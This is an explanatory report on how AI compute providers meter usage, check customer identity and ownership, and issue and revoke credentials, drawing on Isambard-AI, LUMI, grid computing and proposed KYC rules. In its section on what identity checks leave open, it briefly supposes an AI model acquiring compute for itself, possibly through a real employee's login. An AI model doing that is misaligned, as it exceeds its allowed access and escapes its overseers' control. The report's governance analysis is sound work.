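# Metering and authorising remote access to large AI compute clusters

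## Shared AI clusters, their remote users and the harms at issue

An AI compute cluster is a large group of specialised chips, linked closely enough that thousands of them can work on one calculation. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which now do most of the arithmetic behind AI. A big cluster costs hundreds of millions of pounds, so most people who need one use somebody else's over a network. The organisation that runs the cluster is the provider. A tenant is a remote user or customer that controls the software in its own jobs but not the provider's machines.

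Before running a tenant's job, the provider has to check that the tenant is who it claims to be (authentication) and then decide what it may do (authorisation). A researcher can pass authentication but fail authorisation, for instance by logging in under her own name to a project that ended last month.

Most jobs are either training or inference. Training produces an AI model by running software that works through a large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is using a finished model to answer a request. Providers usually measure both in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip reserved for one hour, whether or not it is busy. Regulators tend to use FLOP instead. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and the total number of these operations measures the size of a training run.

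### Three kinds of access

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is a national research supercomputer with 5,448 NVIDIA GPUs, designed for both training and inference (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024, *Isambard-AI*). It ranked 15th in the world in November 2026 (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*). Researchers at 43 universities have run 414 projects on Isambard-AI and Dawn, its smaller counterpart at Cambridge. The UK's science ministry, DSIT, offers researchers and start-ups free time on the national machines (DSIT, 2026, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*). An entry-level call reposted by Startup Networks gives each project up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months. Companies also train models on Isambard-AI, including one that Covill reported on in November (2026, *AI firm uses Bristol supercomputer to train UK-controlled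 model for sensitive sectors*).

CoreWeave, a US company, rents out GPUs commercially. In its third-quarter results, CoreWeave (2026) reported more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power, over 300 times what Isambard-AI draws, and listed OpenAI and Cohere, both developers of large models, among its customers. It also reported a backlog of about $132.5 billion in contracted future revenue. Customers that large presumably negotiate with the provider for a long time before they get access, which gives it far more chance to learn who they are than it has with a customer who simply signs up with a credit card.

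A customer using a hosted model sends a request, usually text, through a web page or programming interface. The provider runs a finished model on GPUs it controls and returns the answer. Anthropic, a US developer, sells access to its Claude models this way. The customer rents no chips and controls no software on them, so it is not a tenant in the strict sense. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the fullest argument for using providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, excludes such services from its definition of a compute provider for much the same reason, but adds that the oversight it proposes could still help there. Governments have already taken an interest in who uses hosted models. Olson (2026) reports in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that in June the White House briefly barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models.

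### One job, from login to bill

Suppose a doctoral student in Leeds wants to train a small language model on Isambard-AI, under a project award that her supervisor holds. She signs in through a browser with her university account and receives a signed certificate valid for 12 hours, as the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)* explains. The provider can check her identity at this step, and it relies on her university to do so. At her first login she must also accept a contract, and the centre records the date she accepts it, according to its *Policies*. The centre's *Access Terms* define "you" as the institution she works for, so her university is responsible for what she does.

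Under the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy*, a user has a separate user name for each project and may use it only for that project's work. The user name therefore links every job to an award with a stated purpose, but it does not ensure that the job serves that purpose.

She connects to a login node, a shared machine for editing files and preparing work, where heavy computation is forbidden. There she writes a short script that lists the commands to run and the hardware they need, and submits it to Slurm. This scheduler holds everyone's requests in one queue and assigns hardware as it comes free. According to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *How Isambard works*, a job can start only when hardware is free and the project's budget has enough credit to cover the full running time she requested. Neither condition depends on what the script computes. Slurm then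 assigns her some or all of a compute node, which holds four GPUs, and takes it back when the job ends.

While the job runs, the provider could check what kind of computation it is and what it is for. Heim and colleagues think that billing records and basic technical data, which providers already hold, are probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference. To find out finer details, such as what data a model is learning from, the provider needs access to the tenant's code and files. On Isambard-AI those files are on the centre's own storage, and the acceptable use policy makes all activity subject to the University of Bristol's rules on investigating computer use. Staff therefore seem able to investigate a suspect account, though that falls far short of checking every job.

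The last step is billing, where the provider records the quantity of computing used. Bristol bills in node-hours, each being one whole node for one hour, and the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Accounting* equates a node-hour with four GPU-hours. The student who takes two GPUs for ten hours uses half a node, so the centre charges her project 5 node-hours. But the centre bases the charge on the largest share a job takes of the node's GPUs, processor cores or memory. If she also takes all 288 processor cores, the charge doubles to 10 node-hours, and anyone who multiplies by four to recover GPU-hours will get 40 for a job that used 20. Billing records are good evidence of computing consumed, but they are designed to tell the provider how much to charge.

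Users do not pay for their GPU-hours, but McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected to spend over £300 million on the machine during its five or six years of service. If all 5,448 GPUs ran without a break, that would come to a little over £1 per GPU-hour, making an entry-level award worth more than £10,000.

The same four points exist on a commercial cloud, but how easily each can be checked differs. A tenant typically starts a virtual machine, keeps it for as long as it likes and pays for the time, so the provider's record may show a month's rental but little about the separate jobs run during it. With a hosted model, each request and answer passes through the provider's software in readable form. Content is therefore the easiest of the four to check, though checking it reduces the customer's privacy.

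### What can go wrong, and which check would show it

Stolen computing time is the most familiar harm. Capacity is scarce enough to be worth stealing. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July 2026 and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). At a free national facility, theft harms the other researchers in the queue. Salmon reports that demand on the UK machines is already close to capacity.

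A thief with a real user's credentials passes the identity check, and also the permission check if the project is live. The theft becomes apparent when a supervisor opens the usage page and finds hours that nobody in the group remembers using. Isambard-AI's accounting helps by breaking usage down by project member, but it doesn't limit how much each member can use, so a single stolen account can use up the whole award before anyone looks. Removing that member blocks new jobs, but running jobs continue until staff kill them on request.

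Use outside the approved purpose is harder to detect, because the user is genuine, the project is live and the hours are within the award. The Bristol policy forbids any activity beyond the scope of the award and names cryptocurrency mining in particular. A breach can lead to suspension and then loss of access, but only a check on the content of jobs could reveal it. Mining might stand out, since it is a different kind of computation from most research. If a chemistry group used an award for training models of molecules to train a chatbot for a friend's company, the job would probably not stand out, because both uses are AI training and differ in their data and intention.

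An undeclared large training run matters where the law attaches duties to the size of a run. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Here a count of GPU-hours does useful work on its own, because it puts a ceiling on the FLOP a tenant can have performed. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues give Isambard-AI's peak as about 21 × 10^18 operations per second at 8-bit precision, the coarse arithmetic that suits AI. Divided among 5,448 GPUs, that gives:

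- per GPU, about 3.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second, or 1.4 × 10^19 per GPU-hour
- for an entry-level award of 10,000 GPU-hours, at most 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP
- for a run of 10^25 FLOP, at least 720,000 GPU-hours, or five and a half days of the entire machine

Real jobs run well below peak performance, so the true requirement is higher. Reaching the European threshold would take more than 70 such awards combined. A provider can therefore rule out that a small project will cross it without looking at the project's code.

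For a large tenant, a provider can conclude less from the GPU-hour count. A million GPU-hours might be one training run or a year of inference for a popular product, and the provider needs some check on the workload's content to tell which. The ceiling also applies only to the hours that one provider can see. A tenant that divides its work among several accounts or companies, known as structuring, can stay under a limit at each.

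Identifying barred organisations takes more than checking who logs in. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires a licence where data centres supply "significant" computing to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An engineer at a Singapore subsidiary can log in under her real name, with a valid certificate and a paid invoice, without the provider learning who owns her employer. The provider has to find that out by examining the customer before and during service. The amount of computing matters only to the extent that it must be "significant", and the content of the work hardly matters because a barred company's training job can look like anyone else's.

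Metering compute is less useful for detecting abuse of a capable hosted model than for detecting large training runs. Someone who asks a model to help write malicious software may need only a few seconds of GPU time, which a meter built to find large training runs will not register as unusual. The evidence is in the user's requests and the model's answers. The user's identity matters afterwards, when the provider wants to close the account and keep the same person from opening another. Measuring the amount of compute used can still help with bulk abuse, such as thousands of automated requests from one customer.

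### Dishonest tenants and dishonest providers

In each of these cases the provider was honest and the tenant was under suspicion. This is the easier situation, and billing systems suit it. Tenants do not administer the machines that run Isambard-AI's scheduler and hold its accounting records. A dishonest tenant can misstate its purpose, lend out its account, split its work or try to disguise training as something else, but it cannot change how many GPUs Slurm reserved for it, or for how long, without breaking into the provider's systems. GPU-hours are therefore among the most reliable information available about a tenant.

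None of this holds if the provider cheats. The staff who run the accounting database can edit it, book a barred customer under another name, or omit a whole hall of chips from the return, and they may have good commercial reasons to. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the US rule puts duties on data centre operators, including those outside the United States. An operator that would lose a large customer by reporting it should not be the only source of evidence. In other cases the provider and the AI developer are the same company, or nearly. Heim and colleagues note that much of the most advanced AI research takes place at or with the largest cloud companies, and insist that a company's internal use should count like any customer's. Their detailed case study rests on a US executive order that the government revoked in January 2025,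 but the problem remains. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

Billing gives some protection against errors in recorded use. A cloud company wants to bill for every hour and its customer wants to pay for as few as possible, so each has a reason to catch the other's errors. Even at Bristol, where the hours are free, a project's leaders can formally query the hours counted against it. An invoice that both sides have accepted is therefore fair evidence of the hours used, unless both gain from a low figure. When a provider trains its own model, there is no invoice.

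NVIDIA's H100, the GPU inside Isambard-AI, already has counters for FLOP, memory accesses and power consumption. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined adversary, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and anyone with access to the chip's firmware can tamper with them. A provider holds the chip and usually controls its firmware, while a tenant normally does not, so the same counter can be good evidence about the tenant but poor evidence about the provider. When Ansari wrote in April 2026, there was no working prototype of a meter built to resist tampering by the chip's owner. He cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to come into wide enough use. Electricity is easier to measure from outside, because a power company can read its own meter at the site boundary. But a climate simulation can draw as much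 power as a training run, and Ansari found no published study of how often the two would be confused if judged by power readings alone.

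## Checking who the user is and who owns the customer

A count of GPU-hours is useful against a dishonest tenant only if the provider can link it to a real person or company. On research machines, the university or employer where the user already has an account vouches for her. Commercial cloud providers have to check customers themselves, which banks call a know-your-customer (KYC) check. A full check covers the customer's identity, its owners and its intended use of the service, and continues after sign-up.

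### How a university vouches for a user

The doctoral student in Leeds never shows Bristol her passport, but her own university presumably saw it when she enrolled. *eID assurance model suitability assessment* (van Dijk, Kuba and colleagues, 2025) reports that universities generally check identity well, partly because EU labour law requires personnel departments to check new staff against national identity documents.

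In an identity federation, many providers agree to accept logins vouched for by many home institutions. National federations each cover one country's universities, and the eduGAIN service links more than 80 of these federations. GÉANT, the collaboration of European research networks, counts over 6,000 participating identity providers (the login services that institutions run) and more than 27 million users.

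eduGAIN guarantees little about the logins it carries. The team that built Isambard-AI's login system, Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, complain that it lacks controls over how carefully each institution checks identity. It also has no minimum list of facts that an institution must send. According to MyAccessID UK's *FAQ*, many British universities send only an opaque code for each user, or nothing consistent. Isambard-AI and Dawn therefore connect through MyAccessID, a GÉANT service that sits between the universities and the supercomputers. The student's login goes like this:

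1. She picks Leeds from a list, and MyAccessID sends her browser to the university's own login page.
2. Leeds checks her password, and probably a second factor such as a phone app, then sends back her name, email address and affiliation.
3. MyAccessID checks that nothing is missing and attaches a permanent identifier, which stays the same across every service she uses.
4. Isambard-AI's software looks her up in its list of projects. If nobody has invited her to one, her registration fails, however good her identity.

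Bristol never has to store a Leeds user's passport details. If Leeds closes her account, her login to Isambard-AI stops working too. If she misuses the machine, Bristol can raise it with Leeds, which knows who she is.

Bristol also inherits any mistake Leeds makes in checking who a user is. Internet2, a US university networking consortium, says its members face growing fraud from "ghost students" and people who trick help desks, and cites an estimate that fraud can cost institutions more than $100 million a year. Most of these fraudsters are probably after financial aid. But a supercomputer could not distinguish a ghost student's university login from a real student's, so only the need for a project invitation would keep the ghost student out.

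### Levels of identity assurance

REFEDS (2023), a body through which the federations agree common standards, has a framework that lets an institution attach to each login a statement of how carefully it checked the person. It defines three levels:

- Low: the user states her own identity. The institution checks that she is a person and that she controls an email address, phone number or similar, but asks for no document.
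- Medium: she presents valid evidence of identity, usually an official document. It appears genuine and reasonably appears to belong to her.
- High: the institution also checks any security features in the document and confirms with a trusted source that the identity exists. It must deliver any login credential it issues into her possession alone.

At the high level, the trusted source can be a person who has already passed the same check. InCommon, the US federation, gives the example of researchers who lead projects. This helps a visiting scientist whose identity documents no local office can verify, but it relies on someone who may badly want that scientist on the project.

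The framework separates the uniqueness of a user's identifier from her identity. This matters for metering because a provider that confuses two people will charge one for the other's GPU-hours. In *The journey to knowing your users*, Sjöström and Adomeit (2023) describe a case from the LUMI supercomputer in Finland in which a university gave two people the same identifier, and one of them found herself logged in as somebody else.

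GÉANT's *What is RAF* describes two ready-made bundles of these requirements, Cappuccino for medium assurance and Espresso for high. Both require a unique identifier and an affiliation no more than a month out of date, so a researcher dismissed on the 1st might still appear as staff on the 28th. Neither covers the strength of the login, such as whether it needs more than a password. REFEDS has separate standards for that.

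LUMI, a machine shared by ten European countries, is the best test so far of whether a provider can insist on such requirements. Its operators decided to require medium or high assurance and a unique identifier, which half the partners said their federations already supported. Puhuri, the project that built LUMI's access system, announced that from 1 March 2023 users who did not meet the requirements would lose access unless they went through a separate identity check. The operators then tracked what universities were sending and found about 15% adoption. Users who saw the warning message complained, and the operators postponed the deadline. Adoption later reached 25%.

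The universities' explanations were mostly administrative. One did not keep the information in its user records, another had set the values wrongly, and a third said its policy did not allow it to promise unique identifiers. Sjöström and Adomeit concluded that the threat of losing access was "too large a cannon", because researchers would lose access over a failing of their university's IT department. The operators instead set up a separate way for users to verify themselves.

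Little had changed by December 2025. Van Dijk and colleagues call uptake of the framework "poor" and say that without it an incoming identity is in effect "junk", even though the university has usually vetted the researcher properly. The LUMI complaints support them on this. Still, a provider that receives no assurance level cannot tell a professor whose passport somebody checked from a person who typed in a name. This is a particular problem for EuroHPC, the European supercomputing programme, where export controls limit some access to scientists from certain countries. An undated GÉANT page lists assurance information as optional for MyAccessID, with a plan to make it mandatory.

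### Users without a participating university

Most companies and government departments are outside eduGAIN. Their staff use Isambard-AI through accounts that the Bristol team manages itself, which Alam and colleagues call an "Identity Provider of Last Resort". Their examples of such organisations include the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. These accounts have no automatic link to the employer, so if a company dismisses an engineer, her login presumably keeps working until somebody tells Bristol or the project ends.

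LUMI's users have more options. According to Puhuri's *MyAccessID account registration*, they can log in with a national electronic identity through eIDAS, the EU system that connects such identities across borders. If they can't, they can open an eduID Sweden account with an email address and then raise its assurance level, for instance with the identity app Freja, which covers most countries. When asked in December 2025 whether the service could support industry users without an identity provider, MyAccessID UK answered "Currently NO" and suggested last-resort accounts or emailed login links, which prove little more than control of a mailbox.

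National electronic identities have uneven coverage, which limits their use as a replacement for these checks. Van Dijk and colleagues put uptake at over 90% in the Netherlands and about 22% in Germany. In summer 2025, Ireland, Iceland and Hungary had no cross-border connections. A national identity also doesn't show where someone works, which a research provider usually needs to know.

### Egan and Heim's scheme for commercial clouds

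In 2023 US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, detail how such a duty could work. They credit Microsoft with proposing the idea earlier, and a 2021 US executive order had already directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies record who opened accounts. Their contribution was to adapt banks' anti-money-laundering rules to GPUs.

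The scheme applies only above a threshold of compute, measured in FLOP. The suggested starting point is the amount used to train the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Billing records are enough to show how close a customer is to the threshold. A customer that orders more than the threshold goes through the check first. If a customer's use grows gradually, the provider gets warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reaches the threshold without having passed the check loses access.

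The provider then collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. It also identifies the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Egan and Heim follow a US Treasury rule, which defines a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over the company, or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. The provider records each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number, and checks these against official registries. The customer also outlines its purpose, and if it plans to sublet the computing, the provider looks into the subtenants.

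After that the provider watches for use that does not match what the customer declared, such as a training-like pattern from a customer that said it would only run finished models. It keeps records of the above-threshold customers it accepts and refuses, but reports to the government only those that match a high-risk profile. Signs of high risk include an entry on a sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or a request for far more computing than leading models need. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could impose fines or make a provider stop serving a customer. Egan and Heim thought the fines essential, because American banks had largely ignored their reporting duties until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

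The threshold depends on a guess that customers will fall far below or far above it. This seems right for training the largest models, since costs differ by orders of magnitude. The scheme would do little about a barred company that rents a few hundred GPUs, which Egan and Heim accepted so as to leave ordinary customers alone. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a later comment by Heim and Egan to the US government, proposed building the scheme on the executive order that the government revoked in January 2025.

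### Tracing one chain of owners

Suppose a company in Singapore wants to rent 2,000 GPUs. All three companies here are invented:

- Kestrel Vision, in Singapore, is the customer. Its two local founders own 10% each and Harbour Light Holdings owns 80%.
- Harbour Light Holdings has its registered office on an island whose company register publishes directors but not shareholders. Yulan Robotics owns all of it.
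- Yulan Robotics, with its headquarters in Shenzhen, is the ultimate parent. Its founder owns 30% and thousands of small investors own the rest.

If a Kestrel engineer signs up with a company payment card, the provider learns that a bank will honour the card and perhaps that the name and billing address match. This is decent evidence that Kestrel will pay, but it doesn't show who owns Kestrel. A stolen card might also pass these checks until its owner noticed the theft.

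The Singapore company register would normally show that Kestrel exists, who its directors are and that Harbour Light owns 80% of it. A provider that checked only the register would see a genuine company with a named owner and no sign of any link to China.

To check ownership, the provider asks Kestrel for a chart of its owners, requests Harbour Light's private list of shareholders and searches Yulan's filings for subsidiaries. Specialised platforms automate much of the searching. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think such checks can expose concealed owners when companies buy chips. They rate the checks as moderately effective, but warn that companies can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. If Kestrel lies and Yulan publishes no list of subsidiaries, the provider may find nothing.

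Even with every document, the provider has to apply the right test. Egan and Heim define a beneficial owner as an individual. The founder's indirect stake in Kestrel is 30% × 100% × 80%, or 24%, just under the limit. A clerk who applied only the percentage test would therefore list no beneficial owner, although a Shenzhen company holds 80% of the customer. The substantial control test should identify the founder if he chooses Kestrel's directors, but applying it takes judgement. The US export rule depends instead on where the customer's ultimate parent is, and that parent is Yulan, whoever holds its shares.

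### What GPU clouds ask for now

There is little public evidence on how thoroughly GPU clouds check their customers in 2025 and 2026, and some of it comes from companies that sell hosting. Cantech's *Why GPU Cloud Pricing Is So Confusing in 2026* reports that customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft must apply for a quota, justify their use and wait days or weeks before renting H100s. The application gives the provider a stated purpose to compare with later use, though it probably exists mainly to ration scarce chips.

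Smaller sellers can be much quicker. Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried GPU.net, a marketplace that advertises 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers, for *ClusterMAX 2.0*, their review of GPU clouds. After some failed bookings, they got one H100 and a machine with two lesser GPUs, each running within about two minutes. Nobody can trace a customer's chain of owners that quickly, so any such check would have to happen at sign-up. This process is reasonable for a single GPU at a couple of dollars an hour, but would be less so for an order of thousands.

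Platforms that serve hosted models authenticate each customer's account, so they know who to bill, and can trace its requests. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes this from "full regulatory KYC". Some data centre projects face stricter conditions because the US government has attached customer checks to particular chip deals, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

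Three GPU clouds, Vast.ai, RunPod and Crusoe, have passed SOC 2 Type II audits, according to Spheron's *SOC 2 Compliant GPU Cloud Providers 2026*. In a SOC 2 audit, an outside accountant examines a company's internal controls, chiefly those that protect its customers' data, and Type II means that the controls worked over a period of months. A cloud could pass without knowing who owns its customers. There seems to be no published independent audit of a GPU cloud's identity checks. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of this kind for chip exporters, but the US has no system for accrediting the auditors.

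### What an identity check leaves open

If the provider does discover that Yulan owns Kestrel, the law determines whether it must turn Kestrel away. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips that they reached remotely in Southeast Asia, at a time when the US had not used its power to restrict this. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that a KYC duty would have closed the gap that let Chinese entities use restricted chips undetected. That may be true for customers hiding behind shell companies, but Alibaba and ByteDance are well known, and the main thing missing in their case was a rule against serving them.

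A provider that knows who owns a customer may still not know what the customer will use the compute for. Egan and Heim admit that a provider will struggle to verify a customer's stated plans, especially if it sells "confidential computing", which uses hardware to stop the provider reading the customer's data. A provider can compare the plans with the customer's line of business, but Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of the equivalent check on chip buyers as low. Yulan, for example, makes robots, so a model that steers military drones would seem to fit its business as well as one that steers warehouse forklifts.

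Resale puts another company between the provider and the user. The H100 that Nanos and colleagues rented from GPU.net turned out to be in a Montreal data centre belonging to NexGen Cloud. This arrangement isn't improper, but the data centre may know only the marketplace, which alone deals with the renter. A customer can also pass the provider's check and then quietly resell access, and the provider may have to rely on that customer to say who the subtenants are.

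A check at sign-up also doesn't show who is using the account six months later. A verified engineer in Singapore can give her password to a colleague in Shenzhen. Egan and Heim raise the possibility that an AI model could try to acquire computing power for itself, and they want providers to confirm that every customer is a real legal entity. That might stop a model from opening an account in an invented name, but it would not stop one from using a real employee's login.

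### Cost, privacy and exclusion

KYC can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the US in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. But they argue that banks check almost everyone, while their scheme would cover only a handful of customers. Those customers already have the same ownership papers for their own banks, and they negotiate contracts worth tens of millions of dollars with sales teams who want to be sure they will be paid. This argument is convincing for a handful of customers, but it weakens if a government sets the threshold low or leaves it vague. Egan and Heim also expected more developers to cross a fixed threshold each year as training runs grew.

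For research users, most of the work of checking identities falls on universities. *Accessing LUMI will require secure identities from institutions*, advice from the Danish federation WAYF, suggested that a university could reduce this work by vetting only the few people who needed LUMI and marking their records.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. A KYC file contains the home addresses and identity numbers of directors and owners, which makes it valuable to thieves. Egan and Heim stress that a provider can run their scheme on billing data without reading a customer's code, but this doesn't protect the people named in the file. They also point out that banks already hold the same details, but the cloud provider's copy is another that could be stolen. Federation shares less personal data, because Leeds keeps the passport details and Bristol receives only a name, an email address and,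 at best, an assurance level.

With a $50 million threshold, small customers have little to fear from the checks, but foreign customers have more. Egan and Heim's possible warning signs include directors who currently hold posts at research institutions in a country of concern, and internet addresses there. Many honest scientists would match. In their scheme a match leads to a report, and refusal is a separate decision, but a cautious provider might well find refusing easier than explaining. Refused customers can also buy elsewhere, and Egan and Heim worried that a purely American scheme would push customers towards countries with lighter rules. They wanted other governments to adopt the same checks, and eventually wanted an international body like the one that has set standards against money laundering since 1989.

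## How certificates, tokens and accounts admit users and are revoked

A provider cannot repeat a full identity check every time somebody starts work, so it checks each user once and then accepts a credential, a piece of data that the user's software presents on later visits. A thief who copies the credential can pose as the user. The damage depends on what the credential allows, how soon it expires and how quickly the provider can cancel it.

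Most of the credentials described here depend on a pair of keys, which are two long, mathematically linked numbers. The user keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. Her computer signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that a signature is hers but cannot forge one. A provider can therefore recognise her without storing a secret that a thief could steal.

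### Certificates on research grids

A grid links computers at many institutions so that a researcher can run jobs on any of them. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid processes data from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. For nearly 20 years its services have relied on certificates in a standard format, X.509, as Bockelman, Chauhan and colleagues explain in *CMS Token Transition* (2025). CMS is one of the collider's experiments. A researcher uses the system like this:

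1. She creates a key pair and sends the public key to a certificate authority, an organisation that the grid's sites have agreed to trust. The authority checks who she is and signs a certificate linking the key to her name, typically for about a year.
2. When she wants to run jobs, her computer creates a second key pair and signs a certificate for it with her long-term private key. This is a proxy certificate, in a format that the internet standard RFC 3820 set out in 2004. It lasts for hours or days.
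3. Her software contacts her experiment's Virtual Organization Membership Service (VOMS), which returns a signed list of her groups and roles. The software puts this list inside the proxy.
4. Her job carries the proxy and its private key to whichever site runs it. The site follows the signatures from the proxy to her own certificate and then to the authority, looks up what her group may do, and allows or refuses each request.

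The proxy certificate lets a job that starts overnight in another country fetch files without the researcher there to type her passphrase. Sending her year-long key to every site instead would be reckless. But the proxy's private key has no passphrase, so anyone who copies the proxy file can act as her until the proxy expires.

Cancelling a proxy early is awkward because grids do not normally keep a list of cancelled proxies. The certificate authority publishes a list only of cancelled long-term certificates, which every site has to keep downloading. To stop a proxy, staff therefore have to cancel the researcher's long-term certificate, which disables all her proxies at once, or ban her name at each site.

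A proxy also tends to give a job far more access than it needs. Because the proxy proves the researcher's identity, a job that only needs to read one file can usually do everything she can. GlideinWMS, software that sends jobs to grid sites, used to rely on a single proxy to reserve computers, give users' jobs access to their experiment's services and secure its own internal messages. Anyone who stole a copy of that proxy could have misused it for all three purposes.

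### The move to tokens

Grids are replacing proxies with tokens, which are short-lived signed messages that list what the holder may access. A token might let whoever holds it read one dataset at one site until three o'clock. The site no longer has to work out what a named person may do, because the experiment decided that when it issued the token.

Grids are moving from proxies to tokens partly because proxies are hard to maintain. Dykstra, Altunay and colleagues (2025), in *Fermilab's Transition to Token Authentication*, say that proxies never came into common use in industry and are increasingly hard to support. Tokens use the same standards as ordinary web logins, so grids can share software with everyone else. Tokens can also carry narrower permissions than proxies.

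Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, uses three kinds of token with different lifetimes:

- A refresh token lasts four weeks, and the software can renew it indefinitely. It stays on a secured server.
- A vault token lasts seven days. It sits on the machine from which the researcher submits jobs and lets her software request access tokens from the server.
- An access token lasts three hours and travels with the job. While the job runs, the system keeps replacing it.

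Fermilab made access tokens short-lived because so many copies travel with jobs that they are the easiest to steal. They still last long enough to give staff some time to repair a broken service before jobs lose access. CMS is aiming for one-hour tokens, and Bockelman and colleagues calculate that this would require its token service to work 99.7% of the time, which allows about 26 hours of failure a year. With week-long tokens, CMS could tolerate a few days of failure.

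Short lifetimes matter because tokens are hard to revoke. A site can check a token's signature without contacting the issuer, which Dykstra and colleagues consider essential for a grid with so many jobs, so it will normally keep accepting a stolen token after the issuer discovers the theft. The issuer can refuse to supply new tokens but must wait for the old ones to expire.

Someone removed from a group can keep access for longer than a token lasts. At CMS, a script copies group memberships to the token server every three hours. If removals are copied the same way and nobody intervenes by hand, someone who leaves a group just after the script runs could still get a new token almost three hours later. They would lose access within about four hours if tokens last one hour, but could keep it for more than seven days if tokens last a week.

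Narrow permissions have a drawback too, because they require more tokens. CMS moved about 900,000 files a day in 2024, and its current software needs seven tokens for each transfer. Separate tokens for each file would therefore require over six million a day. Using one set per dataset reduces this to 40,000 or 50,000, but a stolen token then gives access to the whole dataset.

Accounts published in 2025 show that the move from certificates to tokens on computing grids is well advanced but incomplete. *Addressing tokens dynamic generation, propagation, storage and renewal to secure the GlideinWMS* (Coimbra and Mambelli, 2025) reports that GlideinWMS was using tokens in production by 2022 and now creates credentials that expire and are valid only at the site concerned. Fermilab has used tokens for all its grid jobs since early 2023 and planned to turn off its last user certificates by the end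 of April 2025. CMS had switched most file transfers to tokens by autumn 2024, but in March 2025 it still used X.509 certificates to submit jobs through one of its two main kinds of site gateway. CMS expects to finish the move well before 2030, so grids in 2026 are presumably running both systems.

During the changeover, CMS plans to send jobs with both a token and a certificate, in case the token fails. This is sensible for reliability, but a one-hour token gives little protection if the same job also carries a week-long proxy certificate.

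### A login to Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI opened in 2024 and never had to convert an old grid. Its users mostly reach it through Secure Shell (SSH), a program for typing commands on a distant computer, or through a web page. Traditionally, an SSH user leaves her public key on the remote machine, which accepts the matching private key until somebody deletes the public one. Bristol uses certificates that expire instead. For the doctoral student in Leeds, a login goes through these steps, as Alam and colleagues describe them:

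1. She runs a small program on her laptop, which submits her public key for signing and opens a login page in her browser. Her private key stays on the laptop.
2. She chooses Leeds and logs in there. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues list multi-factor authentication among the machine's requirements, so Leeds presumably has to ask for a second factor as well as her password.
3. Bristol's identity broker, the service that accepts the university's confirmation, checks the project portal to see whether she has a current role and which projects she belongs to. It then issues a role token for a limited time. A project leader's role includes inviting other people, while a researcher's does not.
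4. Bristol's own certificate authority signs her public key. The resulting 12-hour SSH certificate lists her user name for each active project.
5. Her laptop connects to a jump host, a computer that only passes SSH connections on to the right login node. It runs from a read-only copy of its software and contains nothing else that an intruder could use.
6. The login node checks the certificate and admits her to the account for the project she chose.
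7. She submits her job to Slurm.

She sees little of this after the browser page, because the program can set up the connection details for her. If she prefers to work in a notebook (a web page for writing and running code), the broker sends a role token with her browser's request, and she doesn't need an SSH certificate.

The design divides the machines into zones with separate networks. The access zone, which handles logins, runs in a public cloud, away from the supercomputer. Only this zone and the jump host are directly reachable from the internet. The computing zone contains the login nodes and GPUs, and storage has its own zone. Administrators control the machines from a management zone, which they enter over a separate private network after proving their identity with a hardware key. A security zone, in a different cloud account, collects activity logs and sends some to an outside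 company that watches for attacks day and night.

This matters if an intruder reaches a login node. On many older supercomputers, anyone who gained administrator rights on that node could reach much of the rest of the system. At Bristol, the management zone should still be out of reach, and no single administrator account covers every service.

Bristol has several ways to cut off access. A project leader can remove a researcher from the project, and access ends automatically when the project does. If Leeds closes the student's account, she can't get another certificate, though the one she already has may work for the rest of its 12 hours. In an emergency, staff can use what Alam and colleagues call a "kill switch" to end one user's SSH connection and block her from returning, or to shut down the jump hosts and so block everyone. Similar switches exist for web connections and the administrators'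 network. People outside the Isambard team can operate the switches, so they can respond to a weekend attack without waiting for the team.

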